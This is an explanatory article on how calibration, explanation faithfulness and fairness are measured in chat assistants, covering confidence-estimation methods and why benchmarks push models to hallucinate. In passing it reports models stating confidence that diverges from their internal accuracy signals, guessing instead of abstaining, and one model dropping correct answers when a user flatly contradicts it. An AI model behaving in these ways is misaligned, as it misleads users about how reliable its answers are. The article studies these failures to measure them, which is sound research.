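# Uncertainty, explanation and fairness in ChatGPT-style assistants

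## How does a chat assistant differ from the systems these tests were made for?

A chat assistant is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language on almost any subject. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best-known example. The assistant is the whole product, including the app and whatever it stores about the user. Its replies come from a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. The version used in an assistant is called a chat model.

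Anyone who relies on a chat assistant may want to know how likely an answer is to be right, why the assistant gave it, and whether somebody else would have got a better one. Researchers study these questions as calibration, explainability and fairness. All three subjects are older than chat assistants, and many of their standard tests assume a program with a single job. Lending is a common example and illustrates well what the tests measure.

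### A program that decides on loans

Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers, with each one's income, savings and employment, and a note of whether the loan came back. From these records the bank trains a classifier, meaning a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. For each new applicant the classifier computes a probability of repayment, and the bank lends to everyone above some cut-off. There is one task here, with two possible outputs, and after a few years the borrower has either repaid or defaulted, which settles whether the prediction was right. (The bank never learns this about the people it turned away, so even a lender has an incomplete answer key.)

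Confidence is the probability a system gives that a particular answer is correct, and calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition still used in work on language models: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Calibration describes a batch of predictions and is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

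Two numbers summarise how far a system falls short. For the expected calibration error, or ECE, the analyst sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of predictions, and B with the subscript m is one of the M bins. The Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier on weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong:

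$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Take 20 predictions, ten of them at 90% confidence and ten at 60%.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 0.20 | 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 0.00 | 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40 |

Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is half of 0.20, or 0.10. The Brier score is 4.90 divided by 20, or 0.245. Most of the first row's penalty comes from three confident mistakes at 0.81 each.

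Both numbers are useful because ECE is easy to game. The system in the table was right 13 times out of 20. If it had reported 65% every time, its ECE would have been zero, but its reports would no longer have separated the more reliable predictions from the less reliable ones. Its Brier score would have been 0.2275, slightly worse than the 0.225 for a system that reported 70% for the first ten and 60% for the rest. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that, in general, only the true frequencies minimise the Brier score. They add that ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the bins, a choice that papers rarely justify.

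### Reasons for a refusal

An applicant who is refused a loan will want to know why. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed a simple kind of answer, such as telling someone who earns £30,000 that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Anyone with access to the classifier can check this by rerunning it with the higher income.

An applicant may still read too much into a correct explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank, whose refusal letter gives the low balance as the reason. The applicant would naturally assume that more savings would help, that even more would do no harm, and that the advice would still hold if their salary changed slightly. With a complex model, none of this has to be true.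 The explanation is correct about one altered application but may mislead the applicant about similar ones.

Explanations can also fail in a more basic way, by being plausible without being faithful. The field relies on this distinction, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out carefully. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the process that produced the output, while a plausible explanation is one that people find convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that is meant to highlight the words a model relied on. When the model is right, the tool marks random meaningful words, and when the model is wrong, it marks random punctuation. People using this tool would make better decisions, because the sensible-looking highlights go with the correct outputs, but the highlights would contain no information about how the model reached them.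 Users' approval of an explanation, or their success in using it, therefore can't establish that it is faithful.

American credit law contains something close to a faithfulness requirement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender has to list it, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. A lender with a points system can identify the main reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. This method works because the system has a fixed list of factors and a known score for each.

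Where no such list exists, nobody can observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg expected strict faithfulness to remain unattainable and called for a graded measure that would let researchers judge whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

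### Equal rates and altered worlds

Group fairness compares rates across groups. Its simplest version, demographic parity, requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that this rule can exclude a perfect classifier and can permit careless selection in one group. In an invented example, 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 60 in the first group would repay but only 40 in the second. A perfect classifier approves 60 and 40, which violates demographic parity. The bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving 50 good borrowers from the first group and 50 people picked at random from the second.

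Hardt and colleagues proposed comparing people with the same outcome. Equal opportunity requires that those who would repay have the same chance of approval in either group, and equalized odds extends this to those who would default. The perfect classifier now passes. The careless bank fails, because it approves 50 of the 60 good borrowers in the first group (83%) and on average only 20 of the 40 in the second (50%). The drawback is that the analyst must know who repaid.

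Counterfactual fairness concerns the individual. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) counts a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In the everyday version given in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), changing only the race or gender on a loan application should not change the decision.

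The everyday version of the test changes a person's group and keeps everything else the same, whereas Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what group membership does not cause. In their example, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no worse than others. If the insurer looks at the car's colour and never at race, changing the race on the form does not change the premium, so the insurer passes the everyday test. But if the same driver had belonged to the other group, the car might well have been another colour and the premium lower, so the pricing is not counterfactually fair. Passing this stricter test requires a theory of what causes what. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, stresses that equal approval rates cannot replace that theory,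 because for any classifier with equal rates one can construct a causal story that fits the data and makes the classifier counterfactually unfair.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce text, the software picks a token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

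Post-training turns the base model into one that answers. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, also known as instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a question about the capital of India paired with "Delhi". Reinforcement learning often follows. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) explains that in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human preferences serve as the reward signal. Newer recipes have more stages. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows models from the base version through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check,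 such as whether a sum is correct, decides the reward. Every stage changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions.

The last ingredient is the chat template, which is only formatting. When someone types a message, the software wraps it in hidden markers that show where the user's words begin and end, adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and has the model continue from there. The chat is still one long document, and the model predicts how it continues.

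Researchers can study the weights and the chat template separately. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same four-option exam questions to a base model, to its post-trained version in the same plain format, and to the post-trained version inside its chat template. Only the weights differ between the first two setups, and only the format differs between the last two. For each setup, they compute ECE and the Brier score from the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D.

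On a four-option exam, though, a chat model works like the loan classifier, with a short list of possible outputs and an answer key. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that most benchmarks in developers' technical reports are of this kind or close to it (short answers, mathematics, code that passes or fails). The old measures work on these benchmarks without changes, but people mostly use assistants for other things.

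### What conversation changes

The formulas for ECE and the Brier score still apply to free text. They use a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer, from any source. In conversation, both the confidence and the verdict can be hard to define.

A chat assistant can word the same answer in many ways. A language model's probability for a reply is the product of its probabilities for each token, so it applies only to that exact string of text. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.2 to "The capital is Paris". It has put 0.9 on the same answer, but no single string gets more than 0.4. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main obstacles to measuring confidence in free text, along with the fact that the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length.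 Grouping replies by meaning helps, but someone has to decide which replies mean the same thing. Similarly, when two users in a fairness test get differently worded advice, the analyst must decide whether one of them got worse advice.

A single reply can also contain many claims, some right and some wrong. An answer about a medicine might give the right purpose and side effects but the wrong dose. One confidence figure for the whole reply would not describe any of these claims, and it is unclear what it would mean for the whole reply to be "correct". This is mainly a problem for calibration, and the usual remedy is to split the reply into separate factual claims and score each one. It also affects explanation, because the reason for one sentence may not apply to the next.

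An assistant's unlimited range of tasks makes uncertainty, explanation and fairness all harder to assess. Liao and Vaughan point out that people may use the same AI search engine to plan a trip, research a report or write a poem, and that these uses differ in how much accuracy matters and whether anyone can verify the output. Calibration cannot be measured when someone asks which novel to read next, because there is no correct answer. Explanations of a lender's decisions can rely on a fixed list of factors, but an assistant's tasks have no such list. Group fairness may be the hardest to assess. Chu and colleagues note that its measures require class labels and a count of each group's members under each label, and an assistant that drafts letters and chats about illness has no approval rate to compare.

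A chat assistant also usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. This matters most for counterfactual tests, which researchers use to study both fairness and explanation. These tests change one or a few details of the input and check whether the output changes. If a tester changes the name in a message from Emily to Jamal and the reply changes, the difference may be due to chance, so the tester has to run each version many times and compare the two sets of replies. Because of this randomness, researchers measuring calibration also have to distinguish, as Hu and colleagues do, between confidence, which concerns one specific answer, and uncertainty, which concerns the spread over all possible answers.

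Each reply in a chat depends on earlier turns because the template feeds the model the conversation so far. A mistake in the first reply becomes part of the input to the fifth, so counting the five replies as separate predictions overstates how much independent evidence they provide about calibration. The cause of a reply may also be ten messages back, and an explanation based only on the latest message would miss it. Fairness is harder to test because two users who receive slightly different first replies will ask different second questions, and eventually there are no matching replies left to compare.

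Many assistants store notes from past conversations, perhaps a user's job, home town, religion or health, and draw on them later, so two people who type the same words no longer send the same input. This matters for explanation, because a note the user has forgotten may have shaped the answer. It matters more for fairness, because the assistant may now treat its own user differently depending on who that user seems to be. This is a question of first-person fairness, whereas third-person fairness concerns the people an assistant is asked to judge or describe. Memory also raises the same problem as the red car example. A tester can swap the name in a profile, but the user's job and neighbourhood may partly result from group membership, so the tester has to make a causal judgement about which of them should change with the name.

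Finally, an assistant states its own confidence and explains its own answers. The loan classifier outputs a number, and a separate procedure turns its scores into reasons. A chat model generates the answer, the remark that it is 80% sure and the reasons for the answer, all by predicting tokens. The stated confidence is therefore distinct from the probabilities inside the model, and its calibration needs its own test. The reasons, known as a self-explanation, need testing for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 that a text generator trained on human-written explanations produces plausible explanations that are not guaranteed to be faithful, though they had in mind a separate component attached to a classifier. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) extends the concern to language models that explain their own answers, and suggests that RLHF may work against faithful self-explanation.

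## How can anyone tell how confident a chat model is?

To test an assistant's calibration, researchers need a confidence figure for each answer, and a chat model's replies don't come with one. There are five main ways to get it, which differ greatly in cost and in how much access to the model they need.

| Method | What the tester does | Extra cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Reads the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer | Almost none | Output probabilities |
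| P(True) | Asks the model whether the answer is true and reads the probability of "True" | At least one short query | Output probabilities |
| Sampling agreement | Asks the same question repeatedly and compares the answers | Typically 5 to 50 more answers | Text only |
| Verbalized confidence | Asks the model how sure it is | A few more words | Text only |
| Internal probe | Trains a small predictor on the model's internal activity | A set of marked questions for training, then almost none | The model's weights |

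### Token probabilities and P(True)

Token probabilities work best on multiple-choice exams. The answer is a single letter, so the probability of "B" is the model's confidence in B. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with up to 52 billion weights at the AI company Anthropic. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, meaning that their probabilities closely matched how often they were right, if the prompt listed the lettered options before the model chose. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. These were mostly base models, and post-training can make calibration worse.

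A free-text answer has no single token whose probability shows how confident the model is. Multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens penalises longer answers. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, while twenty give 0.12. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in both cases. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but concede that it has little theoretical justification. The mean can also hide a low probability on the one word that matters. If a sentence about a medicine has nineteen routine tokens at 0.99 and a dose at 0.3, the mean is still 0.93.

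P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, avoids these problems by asking the model to judge its own answer. After the model answers, the tester puts the question and the answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". The models tended to overrate their own answers. Showing them several of their other attempts first helped, as did including a few marked examples in the prompt.

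Larger models also did better at this. Researchers often compare confidence measures by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC ignores calibration, since halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.48 for P(True) on two benchmarks with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, which amounts to essentially no signal.

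Chat apps don't display token probabilities, and even developers may be unable to get them. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message GPT-5 models return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". (Logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities, and reasoning models write out working before they answer.) In another post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer does get the probabilities, but for answers the model gave with reasoning switched off.

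### Asking the same question again

Because a chat model's replies are partly random, a tester who sees only text can gauge its confidence by asking the same question several times. If ten runs give ten different answers, the model was probably guessing. The simplest measure is the share of runs that give the most common answer, which is easy to count for multiple-choice answers but harder for free text.

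Farquhar and colleagues solved this with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. They sample ten answers and use a second language model to sort them into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share a group. The entropy then depends on the share p of answers in each group c:

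$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

This is the discrete version, which needs only text. The full version weights the answers by their token probabilities and performed about equally well.

Suppose that seven of ten answers say Paris, in varied wordings, and three say Lyon. Grouping them by city gives shares of 0.7 and 0.3, so the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61 nats, the unit for entropy in natural logarithms. If all ten wordings differ and the tester counts each separately, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. That is the highest possible value for ten answers, and the same as if they had named ten different cities.

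The grouping can go wrong. When the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The method counted these as two meanings and flagged a probable error. Semantic entropy still did well overall, with an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, against about 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.70 for P(True). The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all small or weak by current standards.

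### Mistakes that never vary

If all ten answers are Lyon, they form one group with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy is zero, the same as for ten correct answers. The method measures how much the answers vary, and a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed, and say that it does not help with consistent errors.

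Consistent errors are common enough to matter. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave the identical output in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the AUROC of semantic entropy fell to 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions.

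*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest audit of agreement between a model's repeated answers. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 50 answers to each of their assigned questions from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1's answers reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of entries, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall, but its answers agreed with each other less often, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct, which inflates all these error rates.

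Some of the agreement that made GPT-4.1 look confident came from a tendency to pick certain letters, regardless of the science. When Ding shuffled the options, the model settled on the same answer text in every order for only 56% of questions.

A smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models, with 48 questions and ten samples each, gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least eight of the ten samples on 88% of questions, and that answer was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. A second opinion from another company's model is also weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions, and on ten of those they chose the same wrong option.

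On easier material, a model can be right nearly all the time and still give no sign of which few answers are wrong. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) asked several models questions from the American law school admission test, five times each. The strongest models, including GPT-5, gave the same answer all five times on 92–97% of questions in the official test, and they repeated their few errors every time.

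Rewording the question catches some of these cases. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. In the first, the model gets the original question wrong but answers at least one equivalent wording correctly. In the second, it gets every wording wrong without expressing any doubt. The paper uses "confabulation" only for the second kind, which is almost the reverse of Farquhar's usage. A tester who varies the wording may notice the first kind, but can't distinguish the second kind from knowledge this way.

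### Asking for a number

Verbalized confidence is the easiest method that works with any assistant. The tester asks for an answer and a percentage for how confident the model is in it. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a request for a single number lets the model focus on the answer it was already most likely to give. The tester can instead ask for the top two candidates with a probability for each, or for a full list of candidates, including "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 100%. With the full list, a higher probability for one answer leaves less for the others.

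ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models for an answer and a percentage on 200 private four-option questions. These included spatial puzzles, precise calculations, and requests for a particular word in a well-known book. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Someone who guesses at random and always reports 25% can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with the one human tester, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question.

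Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser's 0.1875. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all the percentages it reported were either around 25% or above 80%. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so even a well-calibrated model can score worse than the random guesser. For example, a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. That is the worst expected score for a perfectly calibrated model, so Flash-Lite's percentages were clearly misleading.

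Assistants often use words to express how confident they are. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) converts phrases like "very likely" into numbers, using the values people attach to them. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's phrases predicted its errors better than token probabilities or semantic entropy did. Over a broader range of benchmarks, the phrases did worse than the strongest other methods, which suggests that models and people use these phrases differently.

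### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a small predictor, often a weighted sum, that estimates something from these activations. To build a confidence probe, a researcher records the activations for many questions with known answers, marks the model's replies right or wrong, and fits the weights so that the sum predicts which replies were right. The probe can then estimate how likely the model is to answer a new question correctly before it starts to reply.

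This method is hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant because users ask about anything. Kadavath and colleagues trained a similar predictor on trivia. It still helped to identify which mathematics and code questions the model could answer, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated there. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a simpler probe did worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes probes trained to predict semantic entropy, which don't need marked answers. These probes also avoid repeated sampling but, like semantic entropy itself, they miss mistakes that the model makes repeatedly. Probes trained on correctness can do better. In *The Confidence Manifold*, they scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy.

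A model's stated confidence is less accurate than one might expect from the good signal in its activations. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, March 2026) offers an explanation. Miao and Ungar tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on questions from MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They had each model answer every question 50 times and used the share of right answers as its real accuracy on that question.

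Miao and Ungar then trained two probes. One predicted real accuracy from activations recorded when the prompt asked only for an answer. The other predicted stated confidence from activations recorded when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating. In the base version of Qwen, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with real accuracy.

Each probe identifies a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. A low value alone is weak evidence that the probes track separate signals, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. So the researchers also deleted the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the confidence probe kept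 96–99% of its explanatory power. The model's reported confidence seems to depend very little on the internal signal that tracks whether it will be right.

When the model was asked only for a confidence rating, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it was asked for a solution in the same prompt, the directions became opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, so working that the model has already written can't be the cause.

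They then tried to make the stated confidence follow the accuracy signal. The accuracy probe supplies a target for each question. While the model states its confidence, the software adds a multiple of the confidence direction to the model's activations. The multiple is chosen so that the stated number matches the target on average. The table gives the expected calibration error on MATH, in percentage points.

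| Model | Stated confidence | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

The paper summarises this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, though its figures range from about 3.4 times for Qwen to 10.6 times for Mistral. The steered number contains no information about accuracy beyond the probe's estimate, which a developer could display next to the answer. The experiment is more important as evidence that a model's stated confidence can be badly wrong while its activations hold a much better estimate. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, where training a model to state its confidence appeared to sharpen a signal already present. It is an open question whether the separation Miao and Ungar found also holds in the much larger models behind commercial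 assistants.

### Long answers

All these methods need an answer that is right or wrong as a whole, so researchers score longer replies claim by claim, usually using a language model to split the reply into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of this approach on biographies and on science and geography answers from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

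A simple method worked about as well as any. The model writes ten more replies to the same prompt, and a smaller program estimates how strongly each one supports a claim in the original reply. The average is the claim's score. A reply in this study had about 25 claims, so scoring it took around 250 comparisons. The AUROC for separating correct claims from incorrect ones ranged from 0.67 to 0.79. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. The scores are better for ranking claims than as probabilities, because their expected calibration error was rarely below 0.1.

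Farquhar and colleagues had used a different method on GPT-4's biographies. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers each question several times from scratch. If the new answers vary in meaning, the claim is suspect. This approach never scored above 0.66 in the newer comparison, and Bouchard and colleagues explain why, using as an example the claim that the comedian Katherine Ryan was an actor. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, so varied answers don't show that the claim is wrong, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. Farquhar and colleagues had worked with larger pieces of text, where this problem is less severe.

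The size of the pieces also changes how accurate a model looks. In the same biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of claims were correct but only 46% of sentences, because one false claim makes the whole sentence count as incorrect. The splitting is not always complete. *IUQ* (2026) gives the example of a "claim" that someone was born in 1976, in Osaka, which combines a claim about the year with one about the place.

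Claim-by-claim scoring misses several things. Bouchard and colleagues excluded subjective claims because nobody can definitively verify them, so much of the advice people seek from assistants would get no score. The scores also don't cover omissions or the reasoning that connects the claims. A reply about a medicine can contain only true claims but leave out a dangerous interaction, or reason badly from true claims to a bad recommendation. Getting one figure for the whole reply also requires combining the scores. Averaging them tracked overall accuracy best in this study, but a reply can have a high average even if its one wrong claim is the dose.

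### Which method to use

No method is best in every setting. Ding compared three of them on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, followed by stated confidence at 0.21 and P(True) at 0.19, but with so few questions the differences could be chance. For stated confidence, the software could extract a usable percentage on only 39 of the 50 questions.

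Token probabilities vary most in reliability from model to model. In Miao and Ungar's tests on MATH, the expected calibration error of token probabilities was between 68 and 75 points, far worse than that of stated confidence. For whole biographies, Bouchard and colleagues found that average token probability correlated with accuracy at 0.47 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, but at only 0.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. A measure that works on one model may not work on another, so developers have to test it on each model with questions whose answers are known.

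An ordinary user sees only the text, so they can judge a model's confidence only from how confident it says it is or by asking the same question several times. Repeated asking works best with the question reworded each time, in a new chat with memory switched off, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. If the answers conflict, the user has good reason to check another source. Matching answers are weaker evidence of correctness than they seem, especially on hard questions or where a popular misconception exists.

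Challenging an assistant's answer in the same chat is a poor way to tell how confident it is. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested what happens when a user disputes an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state higher confidence when it was right, but was extremely susceptible to flat contradiction. A user who says "that's wrong" and gets an apology may have talked the assistant out of a correct answer.

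## Why do chat models guess when they could say "I don't know"?

Chat models often answer questions that they have almost no chance of getting right. In May 2025 the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, and "abstention" to mean declining to answer.

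*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why chat models guess. First, for statistical reasons, a base model that imitates its training text well will make false statements about facts it had no way to learn. Second, most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses scores better than one that admits it doesn't know. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version with added experiments in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

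### Writing text and judging it

The statistical part is a reduction, a proof that one problem is at least as hard as another. Here, writing valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a given text is valid.

In the proof, all plausible texts of some kind fall into a set V of valid texts, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. The training data are a sample from a much larger body of source text, assumed to be free of errors. Half the examples in a judging test come from the source text, and the other half are drawn at random from E.

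Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. The rule is to accept a text as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise to reject it. The theorem relates the share of the test that this rule gets wrong to the share of the model's own writing that is false:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misjudgement rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

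The first correction, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a person's birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The second correction, δ, measures how far the model's output departs from the source text. It is the difference between the shares of the two that lie above the 1/|E| threshold.

The factor of two comes from the composition of the test. The rule accepts an error only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misjudgement rate.

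Rejected valid texts require another step in the argument. If a third of the source text falls below the threshold and δ is near zero, about a third of the model's output falls below it too. But at most |V| valid texts are below the threshold, and the model gives each a probability of 1/|E| or less, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of its total output. Everything else the model writes below the threshold must be an error.

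A single birthday illustrates the bound. Suppose the source text always gives the date when it mentions this person's birthday, but none of those passages made it into the training data. The model has no reason to favour any date, so it gives each of the 365 a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. The model's error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

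### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. For facts like this, where each right answer is random and unrelated to the rest, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler rule. A base model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

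The errors come from birthdays the model never saw, as it can memorise even those that appeared only once. The share of birthdays that appeared once is used to estimate how common the unseen ones are, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen every species on their list dozens of times has probably seen most of the local birds, while one whose list is full of single sightings should expect new ones.

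The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, has some corrections of its own:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s \;-\; \frac{2}{|E|_{\min}} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here s is the once-only share, N is the number of training examples, and |E|_min is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a billion examples and 364 wrong dates, the two middle terms are each about half a percentage point, so the bound falls from 20% to 19%. The bound is nearly tight, because a model that memorises every date it has seen and otherwise picks one at random would have an error rate of about 20%.

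The theorem assumes that users ask about people as often as the source text mentions them, and that there is only one way to write each answer. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse where these assumptions fail or where the training data contain mistakes. By contrast, nearly all capital cities appear many times in the training data, so the bound for them is zero or less, and models rarely get capitals wrong in practice.

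Some hallucinations need a different explanation. Titles of books and papers tend to appear in many places, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Models also make spelling errors. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out first, counted correctly.

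### Why a model that abstains escapes the bound

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows for this through δ. In the birthday example, this model puts all its probability on "I don't know", which is far above the threshold. The source text always gives the date, and the model's probability for that answer is below the threshold. So δ is 1, and the right-hand side of the inequality is negative.

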